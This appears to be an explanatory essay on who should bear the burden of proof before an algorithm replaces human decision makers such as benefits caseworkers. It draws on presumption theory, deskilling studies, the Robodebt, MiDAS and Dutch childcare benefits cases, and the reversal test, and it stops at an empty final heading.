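# Who must prove what before an algorithm replaces a human decision maker

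## Presumptions, burdens and standards of proof

The burden of proof in automated decision-making concerns who must show what before an algorithm replaces a person who makes decisions about other people, such as a caseworker, judge, doctor or examiner. An algorithm here means any automated procedure that produces a decision or recommendation, from a fixed rule to a statistical model or a large language model. Most of the vocabulary comes from lawyers and philosophers, who argued about how to act on incomplete proof long before computers existed.

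Suppose caseworkers at a benefits office read each disability claim and grant or refuse it, and a supplier offers a system that would do this instead. Some of the office's advisers hold that people should keep making the decisions until there is very strong evidence that the system does better. Others reply that this default shields the errors caseworkers already make, because nobody asks the caseworkers for any evidence.

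The advisers who want strong evidence before automation rely on *default trust in people*, the presumption that people keep making a decision unless someone proves the case for automating it. They want to delay *takeover*, the point at which the system's output becomes the decision without a person having to decide.

### The three terms

A *presumption* is a claim that people act on as if it were settled until someone shows otherwise. The *burden of proof* is the duty to produce the evidence that would overturn a presumption, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is missing. The *standard of proof* is how strong that evidence must be to meet the burden.

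The burden of proof matters most when the office knows least. If nobody has tested the supplier's system, a presumption in favour of caseworkers means they keep making the decisions, even though nobody has shown that they decide well. With the same lack of evidence, the office would adopt the system if the presumption favoured it.

Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, describe a presumption as a status that a claim can have in a dispute, which places the burden of proof on anyone who would reject it. This status does not establish that the claim is true. Godden (2011), in *Presumptions in argument*, cites the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit for the point that a presumption entitles people to act on a claim but not to believe it. A presumption could therefore justify the benefits office in keeping its caseworkers, but not in telling claimants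 that caseworkers are more accurate.

Part of the burden of proof can move during an argument. Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, gives the example of a murder case in which the prosecution has proved a killing with malice. The defence calls a witness who says the victim attacked the defendant with a knife, and the prosecution answers with a witness who says the defendant had time to run away. The duty to produce the next piece of evidence (the burden of production) passes back and forth, but the duty to persuade the court of guilt (the burden of persuasion) stays with the prosecution. Similarly, once the supplier produces a decent trial of its algorithm, defenders of the benefits office's caseworkers have to answer it, perhaps by showing that the trial left out claimants with mental illness. The supplier then has to respond to that objection, and it still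 has the burden of persuading the office.

### Where "overwhelming evidence" falls

Courts use a few standards of proof. In most civil cases, a party must show that its claim is more likely than not to be true, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities and American lawyers the preponderance of the evidence. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence in some more serious civil matters, such as ending a parent's rights over a child. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. As Engel (2021) notes in *Dr Livingstone, I Presume?*, the area of law tends to determine the standard. Only "more likely than not" has an obvious numerical meaning, a probability above 50%, and courts have mostly declined to put figures on the others.

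"Overwhelming evidence" is not one of these standards, but on a natural reading it sits above clear and convincing evidence and close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. An adviser who demands it is asking the supplier to prove its case about as firmly as a prosecutor must. Criminal courts set their standard so high because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. The adviser's demand could be right too, but it needs a comparable reason, because how high a standard should be depends on how much worse one possible mistake is than the other.

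The phrase is also ambiguous. It can mean that the office should be very sure the system is better, or that the system should be much better, and the first can be true without the second. Suppose reviewers recheck 200 caseworker decisions and 200 system decisions, and find 16 errors by the caseworkers and 12 by the system. If the samples are random and the reviewers start with no view either way, the probability that the system has the lower error rate is about 78%. That meets a "more likely than not" standard but probably nothing stricter. If they instead recheck 5,000 of each and find 400 errors and 300, the error rates are still 8% and 6%, but the probability is above 99.9%. The office can then be much surer that the system is better, but it still has to decide whether a two-percentage-point improvement is worth the disruption.

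Godden gives a reason to be wary of very high standards for overturning a presumption. Nobody has proved the presumed claim, so removing its protected status should take far less than proof of the opposite. Godden and Walton compare a presumption to a bubble that bursts when it meets relevant contrary evidence. After that, anyone who asserts something must argue for it in the ordinary way. On this view, one competent trial in the system's favour would end the automatic advantage of the caseworkers in the benefits office, but it would not show that the system should take over. The supplier would still have to argue for that, and anyone asserting that caseworkers do better would have to argue for their claim too.

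This is compatible with a demand for overwhelming evidence, since Godden and Walton also hold that the force of a presumption depends on its grounds, and the presumption of innocence survives a good deal of contrary evidence. But anyone who makes that demand must separately defend the claim that people should keep the decision when there is no evidence and the claim that they should keep it even when there is quite a lot.

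### Whately's rule

The best-known argument for giving existing arrangements the benefit of the doubt comes from Richard Whately's *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828), in passages added in the third edition of 1830. Whately held that there is a presumption in favour of every existing institution. He accepted that many, perhaps most, could be improved, but he placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes an alteration, because "a change is not a good in itself".

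Whately used "presumption" to mean that the other side has the burden of proof, not that a claim is probably true. When a court presumes a prisoner innocent, it requires the accusers to make their case. It does not suppose that most prisoners are innocent, and it does not take this one's innocence for granted, or it would release the prisoner at once. Whately compared the side with the presumption to troops in a fortress, who may be strong enough to hold the walls but too weak to win in the open field.

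*Elements of Rhetoric* also says that an argument against an existing institution should show that a change for the better is possible, and that pointing to an inconvenience is not enough. So a critic who shows that caseworkers get 8 claims in 100 wrong has not yet met the burden, because the system might get 12 wrong. The critic needs to compare the system with a *human baseline*, the measured performance of the people who make the decision now. Many arguments about automation make the mistake of comparing the machine with perfection, or the caseworkers with an untested machine.

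Whately's rule supports default trust in people less than it seems to, because it favours whatever is already in place. His own example was Christianity, which had the presumption against it when the apostles first preached it and in its favour once it was established. By the same reasoning, if an office installed an automated system ten years ago, the presumption would now favour the system, and anyone who wanted to bring caseworkers back would have to prove that they do better. Anyone who thinks human judgment deserves protection as such needs another argument.

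Whately also allowed one presumption to rebut another, as when someone proposes lifting a restriction. The presumption against change counts against the proposal. But Whately wrote that every restriction is itself an evil, so there is also a presumption in favour of removing it, and its defenders must then prove that it is necessary. If a regulation forbids the benefits office to automate, the supplier can make the same argument for lifting it.

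Several critics have concluded that the rule is arbitrary. Walker, in *Whately on Presumption and Burden of Proof*, accuses Whately of building it to suit his own religious beliefs. Whately put the burden on those who reject infant baptism, because the practice was long established. But he put the burden on those who relied on the authority of church tradition, which theologians had also accepted for many centuries. Whately has a partial answer, since he said that the presumption can lie on different sides for different parties, and his own church had already rejected the doctrines in question. But if everyone may presume in favour of the body they already belong to, the rule cannot settle a dispute between two bodies.

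Godden and Walton complain more generally that Whately never explained what justifies a presumption, and relied on common sense to identify presumptions and to decide which of two should prevail. They also report the logician Alfred Sidgwick's 1884 objection that rules about presumptions need an authority to lay them down, which everyday argument lacks. This objection has less force against a benefits office, which answers to a legislature that can lay down whatever rule it likes. But it is then fair to ask whoever chose the rule for their reasons.

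### What can justify a presumption

Edna Ullmann-Margalit's "On Presumption" (1983) treats a presumption as a rule for people who have to act before they know enough. Under the rule, people who know one fact proceed as if a second were true, unless they have sufficient reason to believe it is not. For example, a court that knows a child was born to a married couple proceeds as if the child were legitimate. Godden and Walton report her observation that the need to reach some answer does not settle which answer to reach, so each presumption needs an independent justification. That justification can be epistemic, moral or procedural.

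On Ullmann-Margalit's account, a presumption may be justified because it is more often right, because its errors do less harm, or because it lets a procedure go ahead. Her account concerns disputed facts, whereas choosing between caseworkers and a system means deciding who should act. It still applies well enough if the presumed fact is that claimants will fare at least as well with a person deciding. Default trust in people can then be tested against each of the three justifications.

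*Is it more often right?* For the benefits office, the question is whether caseworkers decide more claims correctly than the system would. If the office knew the full answer, it would hardly need a presumption, so the test matters when it has only partial evidence, such as results from a similar system elsewhere. Assurances from the people involved deserve some scepticism. Whately accepted a presumption in favour of experts in their own field, but thought it should be weighed against their bias towards whatever raises them above outsiders. The same applies to experienced caseworkers and the supplier's engineers.

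A benefits office deciding whether to replace caseworkers with an algorithm can make two mistakes. It can keep the caseworkers when the system would have done better, so that some claimants go on losing money they are owed. Or it can install a system that does worse, and a single fault might refuse everyone with the same condition before anyone notices. If the second mistake is more serious or harder to undo, that supports trusting caseworkers by default, even if the system is slightly more likely than not to be better. With a year-long backlog, the comparison can instead favor the system, because every month of caution harms people who may have little to live on.

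A presumption in favor of human decision makers allows claims, which arrive every day, to be decided while the argument over replacing them continues. Keeping the caseworkers is easiest because they are already trained and the forms and appeals are designed around them. This is a good reason to have a default, but a rather weak reason to keep it once a working system is ready to take over.

Ullmann-Margalit thought that probability was neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a presumption. Engel replies that this is too strong if it means that evidence about what is likely plays no part, since such evidence is central to rebutting a presumption. So in the benefits office, a defender of default trust may argue from the harm that errors cause, without claiming that caseworkers are more accurate, but cannot dismiss the supplier's accuracy figures as irrelevant.

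Another possible ground probably underlies much ordinary trust in officials. The argumentation theorist Fred Kauffeld held that we may presume people will do what they are obliged to do, because they risk blame or punishment if they fail. Caseworkers, unlike computer programs, can lose their jobs over careless refusals. Godden and Walton reply with the example of a soldier who must raise the flag at dawn but tends to oversleep. We are entitled to expect him to raise it, in the sense that we may hold him to account, but we have no good reason to predict that he will. Accountability may well be worth having for its own sake, but it is weak evidence that caseworkers decide claims correctly, and the office would do better to check whether they do.

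### What the system would take over

AI can be used for benefit claims in different ways. The system may *advise*, recommending an outcome while a caseworker decides. It may *decide subject to review*, in which case its decision takes effect but a person may check and overturn it. Or it may *decide alone*, with nobody checking. A useful test for telling advice from decision is what happens if the caseworker does nothing. If the claim stays undecided, the system only advises. If a refusal letter goes out, the system has already replaced the caseworker as decision maker, even if the decision can be reviewed later. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a caseworker who signs every recommendation unread is still the decision maker on paper.

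An office can mix these arrangements, for example by letting the system grant claims alone while a person decides every refusal. In *Elements of Rhetoric*, Whately argues that the reformers of the Reformation had to justify each change they made but did not have to defend what they left alone. By the same reasoning, the supplier must prove that automatic grants are sound, but need prove nothing about refusals until someone proposes to automate those too. Evidence from one arrangement does not always apply to another. A trial in which caseworkers saw the system's advice and corrected some of it measures how the two perform together, not how the system would perform alone.

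Finally, who should decide claims is a separate question from whether a particular decision was right. A decision can be right or wrong whether or not the caseworker or system behind it was authorised to make it. The choice of decision maker affects thousands of claims, so a single decision, good or bad, does not show whether the system should stay. A claimant may have to prove a disability to receive support, but should not also have to prove that the system is unreliable. The burden of proof on reliability belongs to whoever proposed the replacement and has access to the records.

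## Deciding who must prove: the case for trusting people by default

A benefits office that has tested neither its caseworkers nor the supplier's system does not know which decides claims better. The case for trusting the caseworkers by default therefore needs reasons that would hold even if the two were equally accurate. Some people think a claimant is owed a decision made and explained by a person, whatever the error rates. But most arguments for the default are about how much harm a system could do, who would find out, and whether the office could go back to using caseworkers.

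### Errors that arrive together

A *correlated error* is the same mistake made in many cases at once because one system decides them all. Suppose 100 officials each decide 1,000 claims a year, and each has an independent 1% chance of misreading a rule and applying it wrongly all year. On average, one official does, and 1,000 of the 100,000 claims go wrong. The chance that five or more officials misread the rule is only about 1 in 300. A single system with the same 1% chance of applying the rule wrongly has the same average, but it has a 99% chance of making no such error and a 1% chance of getting all 100,000 claims wrong.

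The argument for caution is that an algorithm concentrates errors that people would spread out, and that concentrated errors do more harm than the same number spread out. If so, matching people's average accuracy is not enough to justify replacing them.

Concentrating the risk in one system probably adds to the harm, which gives the office a reason to prefer the officials even though each claimant's own risk is 1% either way. A tribunal that can hear 5,000 appeals a year could deal with one official's 1,000 mistakes in a few months, but it would need twenty years to deal with the system's 100,000. A claimant wrongly refused by one official may also reach a different official on a second attempt, whereas the system will give the same answer again.

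On the other hand, the example makes the officials look better than they are by assuming that they err independently. Real officials share a manual, a training course and managers. If the manual is wrong, all 100 of them may be wrong together.

The best reply is that an error in a central system is easier to find and repair. When a system misapplies a rule, it gets the same kind of claim wrong every time, so complaints form a pattern, whereas one official's misreading may go unnoticed for a whole year. Once a programmer has corrected the rule, the office can rerun every affected claim. If the office notices the fault after a month, the system has got about 8,300 claims wrong, and the average number of wrong claims falls from 1,000 a year to about 83.

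This works only if someone is looking for the pattern and is willing to stop the system, and governments have sometimes been very unwilling. So it seems more useful to ask the supplier and the office how they would detect a wrong rule, and who would switch the system off, than to ask for higher average accuracy. The office can also limit the damage by giving the system a twentieth of the claims at first.

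### Who holds the evidence

Requiring the developer to prove that a system is safe also gives it a reason to produce evidence. The developer has the code, the test results and the engineers, while claimants have none of these and regulators often have less money and expertise than the firms they supervise. If developers can sell a system until somebody else proves it harmful, they can avoid having damaging results to disclose by never testing it.

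The legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale (2022), in *From Transparency to Justification*, observe that policymakers tend to presume that firms' AI is legal and to investigate only when they suspect wrongdoing. They propose the opposite presumption, "unlawfulness by default". Before deploying a system, the developer would have to show that it meets requirements for five things:

- security
- non-discrimination
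- accuracy
- appropriateness
- correctability

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) turns this into a licensing scheme for high-risk systems, with audits or licence renewals to catch developers who later drop their standards. Malgieri and Pasquale also argue that waiting for harm makes it harder for regulators to act. When Italy's data protection authority acted in 2023 against ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, many users had already come to depend on them, and losing them caused distress. Asking for the evidence first avoids a choice between tolerating a bad system and taking it away from people who rely on it.

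A case from American hospitals shows why a developer's own figures may not be enough. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) recounts how the health software company Epic released a tool in 2017 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed that the tool would rank a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool, but in 2021 outside researchers measured the rate at 63%. Epic later stopped selling this one-size-fits-all version.

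One objection to licensing is that it favours large firms, which can afford the lawyers and the tests. Malgieri and Pasquale answer that a regulator could start with the largest firms' most troubling practices, such as systems that affect more than a million people, and extend the duties gradually. They also concede that a start-up can build something very risky, such as a system for scoring students, so they prefer graded duties to exemptions for small firms. That is sensible, though it removes some of the relief they had offered small firms.

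Phasing in the requirements does little to address the other common objection, that licensing delays the benefits of better systems. If caseworkers get 8% of 100,000 claims wrong each year and the system would get 6% wrong, each year the regulator spends on the application results in 2,000 more wrong decisions. So if the developer has to produce evidence, the regulator needs a deadline for reviewing it.

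The list of five requirements also lacks a comparison with the human baseline. A system could fail a fixed accuracy requirement and still do better than the caseworkers, or pass it and do worse. The supplier cannot make that comparison alone, because the records of the caseworkers' decisions belong to the office. If whoever has access to evidence should have to produce it, the supplier should have to measure the system and the office should have to measure its caseworkers. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, has proposed a related burden for agencies that rely on human oversight.

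### Changes that are hard to undo

It makes sense to want more evidence for replacing caseworkers than for keeping them, because wrongly replacing them is much harder to reverse. If the office keeps its caseworkers and later learns that the system was better, it can install the system next year. But if it replaces them and then learns that they were better, it may not be able to get them back. They will have found other jobs, nobody will have trained their successors, and any who stayed will be out of practice.

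The best-known evidence that people lose skill quickly comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced polyp-spotting software at the end of 2021. The centres didn't use the software every day, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it once they had got used to it. They compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

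In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they had the software. Someone who looked only at that period would have credited the software with a gain of about three points, but the rate was no higher than the doctors had achieved earlier without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same effect may have inflated the results of published trials. An office planning to automate should therefore measure the human baseline before staff start using the system.

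The study has serious limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It did not randomly assign patients to the earlier and later periods, and the later patients were younger and more often men. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Doctors working faster would probably have found less even if they had lost no skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument, which could have made a large difference.

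A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the software was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but that difference nearly disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations.

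The two results do not strictly contradict each other. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure were 0.69 times what they had been. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the corresponding figure was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is consistent with a modest loss, but a loss as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely, at least in Norway. The comparison is rough because the Norwegian researchers counted polyps by size and the Polish researchers counted adenomas. It is still unclear whether a few months of working with AI weakens experienced doctors' skills, so an official should not treat the 2025 result as settled.

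The doctors in both studies kept examining patients themselves, so neither study tested what happens when an algorithm takes over. Caseworkers who stop deciding claims would presumably lose more skill, and those the office has dismissed no longer work there.

The strongest reply is that the office chooses how irreversible the change will be. It can keep some caseworkers deciding a random sample of claims, which preserves their skill and lets the office keep comparing their decisions with the system's. This costs money, and a supplier who promised savings may not like it. Waiting can also have irreversible effects. If a caseworker wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant loses her home, she does not get it back when the office installs a better system a year later.

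### Knowledge nobody has written down

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke attacked the French revolutionaries and argued that long-standing institutions embody more wisdom than any one generation could work out for itself. In *The Thing* (1929), G. K. Chesterton argued more narrowly that a reformer who comes across a fence in a road and sees no use for it may remove it only after finding out what it was for.

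In the benefits office, the argument's premise is that caseworkers do useful things that aren't in any manual. A caseworker may have learned that claimants with severe depression often leave the second page of the form blank, and may phone them instead of refusing the claim. The file then contains a complete form and a grant, but no record of the call, so a designer who works from the manual and the files will leave the call out. Anyone who wants to replace the caseworkers should therefore first have to find out what they do and show that claimants will not be worse off.

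In *Against the Dehumanisation of Decision-Making*, Noto La Diega (2018) takes judges as his model and makes the stronger claim that algorithms cannot take over even the easy cases. He argues that interpreting law takes value judgements that are very hard to formalise, and that nobody can tell in advance which cases will be easy. One of his examples is the UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016. Parliament intended the Act to ban "poppers", a recreational drug, and its broad wording seemed to do so. Then the government's drug advisers explained that poppers affect the nervous system only indirectly, which put them outside the Act.

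A program written from Parliament's evident intention would have got this wrong. Some police forces also got it wrong, and one had to apologise for seizing poppers. The example shows that interpretation is hard, but it does not show that people are reliably good at it. Noto La Diega was also writing before large language models, which do not need anyone to turn the law into formal rules first. An office can test whether such a model interprets a benefits rule as well as a caseworker does.

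Chesterton asks for an explanation of why the fence is there, which is much less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The office could meet this demand by watching caseworkers at work and running the system silently alongside them for a few months, then looking into every disagreement. If some disagreements arise because a caseworker learned something in a telephone call, the office can keep the call as part of the process.

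Burke's trust in old practices also depends on bad ones dying out. That may happen where people suffer from their own mistakes and learn from them. But a caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim often hears no more about it, because many claimants never appeal, so a harmful habit can last as long as a useful one. The argument from unwritten knowledge is therefore a good reason for the office to investigate a practice before changing it, but it does little to justify keeping the practice after that.

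### Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

People who favour trusting humans by default often cite the same three cases of governments that automated decisions before checking whether the systems worked. These cases became famous because they went so badly, so they cannot be used to estimate how often untested systems fail, but they can show what sort of test would have stopped these systems.

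The Australian government began Robodebt in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to 2010–11. The scheme compared the income that recipients had to report every fortnight with their annual tax records, using "income averaging", which spreads a person's earnings evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden income the whole time she was on benefits. The department then asked people like her to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.

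The government had reason to doubt the scheme before it started. LSJ, an Australian law journal, reports that the Department of Social Services received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The later public inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed this advice at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme. A pilot did not stop the scheme from expanding. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results.

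Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully raised about A$1.7 billion in debts against more than 400,000 people. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

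Critics were attacking the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, as APRA notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but the government kept raising debts from averaging alone until November 2019. It did so despite numerous tribunal decisions against the method, according to Community Legal Centres Australia in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. This delay is the main evidence against the hope that governments will quickly fix a central error because it is easy to see.

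Stopping Robodebt did not require a high standard of proof. The legal question had an answer before the launch, and comparing averaged income with real payslips for a few dozen people in irregular work would have shown that the averages were inaccurate. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". That supports keeping people involved, but a caseworker who relied on averaging alone would have been slower and still reached the same wrong answer.

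In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. It looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, sent the claimant a questionnaire, and could issue a finding of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. Many claimants never saw the questionnaire, because it went to an online account they no longer used. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment, and the state collected it by taking wages and tax refunds.

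The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the system had made alone and reversed about 93% of them. It had stopped issuing fully automatic findings in 2015, after nearly two years, but a court did not give final approval to a US$20 million settlement for the victims until 2024.

Nobody appears to have checked a sample of the system's accusations before launch. If 93% of accusations are false, the chance that at least half of ten randomly chosen ones are true is about 1 in 3,000. One experienced investigator could have checked ten in a morning, and would almost certainly have found that the system was wrong far more often than it was right. The system would then have failed even the weakest standard, "more likely than not", and would not have been used.

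**The Dutch childcare benefits affair.** In 2013, the Dutch tax administration began using a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud. Wang and colleagues write that the algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents, some of whom ended up owing hundreds of thousands of euros, and that many decisions relied on incorrect data. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

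The algorithm was only part of the reason parents were accused. The model picked out applications for officials to examine, and officials then stopped the payments and demanded the money back. Some parents came under suspicion through fraud investigations unrelated to the model. Until 2019, officials and courts read the rules to mean that a parent could have to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. The model also used nationality as a risk factor, which the Dutch data protection authority later found unlawful.

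It is unclear what evidence anyone asked for before the model went into use. A check for discrimination should have caught its use of nationality, but even a strict check of accuracy alone would have missed much of the harm, which came from what officials did to the parents it selected. So this case supports testing the whole process, including the part that people carry out, more than it supports a higher standard of proof for the model. It also counts somewhat against trusting people by default, since people made the decisions throughout.

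The three cases support a burden of proof that prevents anyone from launching a system when the evidence is missing. They don't show that a benefits office needs overwhelming evidence, since Robodebt and MiDAS would have failed almost any honest test.

### A whole class of systems

Wang and colleagues go further, arguing that one kind of system should count as illegitimate until its developer proves otherwise. These systems, which they call "predictive optimization," use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. A tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend is one example. The category excludes welfare rules that officials write by hand and a computer applies, such as Robodebt's.

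The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight with serious consequences for people. These include COMPAS, which American courts use to assess defendants, and tools for lending, hiring and child protection. They then looked for seven flaws in each:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, and extra tutoring will not keep her.
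- Developers often cannot measure what matters, so they predict a substitute. Courts care about crime, but the data record arrests.
- The training data may not match the people the system judges. Some American courts use a risk tool in places where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data.
- Nobody can predict individual lives very well. A simple model with two pieces of information about a defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137.
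- Adjusting the algorithm cannot remove every disparity between groups. If one group reoffends more often than another, a score that means the same thing for both groups will give them different rates of false alarms.
- Proper explanations and appeals cost enough to eat into the promised savings.
- People change their behaviour to improve their scores, for instance by filling a CV with words from the job advertisement.

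Wang and colleagues report evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. Developers usually justify these tools as accurate, fair and efficient, and the flaws undercut all three claims. Since the flaws come from the method, the researchers expect new systems to share them. They conclude that the burden of proof should fall on the developer, who should have to answer each objection before deployment, and they offer 27 questions for that purpose. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they also call for a stricter standard of proof, writing that the bar for releasing a new application "must be much higher".

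The evidence in "Against Predictive Optimization" is uneven. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, the paper has only partial or circumstantial evidence of each of the seven flaws, which it attributes partly to secrecy and a lack of published research. It also selects its eight systems for the severity of their effects, wide use and documentation, so they are not a random sample of such systems. Showing that a flaw exists does not show how much damage it does. A system that predicts arrests instead of crimes may still make fewer mistakes than a judge.

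Wang and colleagues apply the presumption more strongly in some settings than in others. They accept that a travel agency may use predictions to choose whom to send advertisements, because little depends on it. They want more justification when a government decides, when people cannot go elsewhere, and when the system imposes burdens such as detention instead of providing opportunities. They also allow that a system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would either leave its flaws in place or cause other serious harm.

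That last concession matters most for default trust in people, because people share several of the flaws. A judge deciding on bail is also predicting, also knows more about arrests than about crimes, and rarely learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Wang and colleagues say that social outcomes are hard to predict "with or without machine learning". The replacements they suggest include simple written rules and, when there is not enough for everyone who qualifies, lotteries among those who do. An office could accept their whole argument, stop trying to predict what its claimants will do, and still let a computer apply a written eligibility rule without a caseworker.

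## Deciding who must prove: the case that this default protects existing errors

Robodebt's victims could bring one class action because the same method had harmed them all. When a careless caseworker wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant usually has nobody to sue with and may never learn that the refusal was a mistake. Critics of trusting human decision makers by default say that doing so protects such errors.

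### People as the existing system

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that governments already run on "human algorithms", meaning both the workings of an official's brain and the procedures that legislatures, courts and agencies use to decide things together. They answer critics who call digital algorithms complex, opaque and prone to bias by saying that the human kind are arguably more complex and easier to abuse, so the useful question is which kind works better. Their argument requires only that keeping caseworkers is also a choice, with results that an office can measure, so it holds even for readers who wouldn't use the word "algorithm" for people.

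Coglianese and Lai note in *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022) that people get tired, forget things and favour information that confirms what they already believe, and that groups suppress dissent for the sake of agreement. American judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race, and decisions on social security disability benefits differ markedly between officials. If two officials would decide the same disability claim differently, at least one is wrong, unless the rules allow either decision.

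Coglianese and Lai also cite the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, though they don't claim that AI would have prevented either. These disasters do little for the case for automation. They came from one-off decisions, which mostly fail Coglianese's own conditions for automating. A 2020 report that Coglianese wrote for ACUS, a US federal agency that advises others on their procedures, gives three such conditions for machine learning:

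- Officials can state the goal precisely enough to put it in mathematical terms. "Decide as many claims correctly as possible" will do. "Be accurate and also fair to minorities" won't, until someone defines fairness and says how much accuracy to give up for it.
- There are plenty of data on similar cases. X-rays of miners claiming benefits for black lung disease are much alike, but asylum seekers' reasons for fearing persecution are often unique.
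- The data match the people the system will judge, and keep up as the world changes. An economic forecasting system may fail in an unprecedented recession.

The report covers systems trained for one narrow task. A large language model can apply a benefits rule without learning from thousands of past decisions, so the need for data is now less of an obstacle to building a system. The office still needs past cases to test the system on and has to decide what counts as a good decision.

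If a task meets the conditions, Coglianese would have officials compare the algorithm with human decision makers on how well the agency does its job and how each option affects applicants and the wider public. Officials would rate both options on each point without converting everything into money. They would repeat the comparison for every proposed use, since success at sorting mail is no evidence that a system can decide who gets a pilot's licence. ACUS's report also recommends running the system alongside people for a while before the switch, and evaluating it again soon afterwards, before the agency has permanently lost its experienced staff.

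This leaves the burden of proof roughly where defenders of default trust want it. Coglianese and Lai tell officials to consider whether a system would "lead to demonstrable improvements over the status quo". If nobody has demonstrated an improvement, the caseworkers stay. They reject comparing the system with perfection, and they want the office to examine its caseworkers as closely as it examines the software.

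Daniel Castro of ITIF, an American technology think tank, made a stronger claim in 2019, telling Reuters that holding algorithms to a higher standard than people implies that automated decisions are "inherently less trustworthy or more dangerous". But an office can have other reasons for a higher standard, such as the risk of correlated errors.

### The reversal test

*Status quo bias* means preferring an arrangement merely because it already exists. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred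 what they had and 5.8% preferred the reliable service. The groups may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to believe that so many people happened to have the service that suited them best.

It is easy to accuse an opponent of status quo bias, and the opponent can reply with an accusation of bias towards novelty. Bostrom and Ord, two philosophers who were defending the enhancement of human intelligence, wanted a way to settle such disputes. Their reversal test has four steps:

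1. Someone believes that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse overall.
2. Ask them about changing it in the opposite direction.
3. If they think that would also make things worse, they have to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side.
4. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

A quantity can usually take many values, and few of them are better than the values on both sides. Suppose a benefits office lets a system decide 30% of claims alone, and a manager opposes both raising the share to 40% and lowering it to 20%. Suppose also that the best share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and that results worsen at the same rate on either side of it. Then 30% beats both alternatives only if the best share lies between 25% and 35%, which has a probability of 10%. The manager could be right, but needs to give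 a reason for preferring 30% to both alternatives.

There may be a good reason for automating only 30% of claims. Perhaps entitlement in those claims follows directly from a date of birth and a contribution record, while the rest take judgment. The office can check this by looking at the next-simplest tenth of claims. If those are simple too, the manager's reason supports automating them.

Bostrom and Ord warn that the test is less conclusive for large changes. If the options in the example were 0%, 30% and 60%, then 30% would be the best of them whenever the ideal share lay between 15% and 45%, and the probability of that would rise to 30%.

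The test works badly for an office that has automated nothing. The office can't reduce its share of automated decisions below zero, so there is no opposite change to consider. Zero could also be the best share without any coincidence, if every increase does harm.

Bostrom and Ord designed the test for quantities that vary continuously, such as intelligence or lifespan. The share of decisions automated isn't much like these, even above zero. A move from 30% to 40% could mean automating the simplest remaining claims or the hardest ones, with very different results. And when a system goes from advising caseworkers to deciding alone, there may be no intermediate arrangement to compare with the two.

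### Poison in the water

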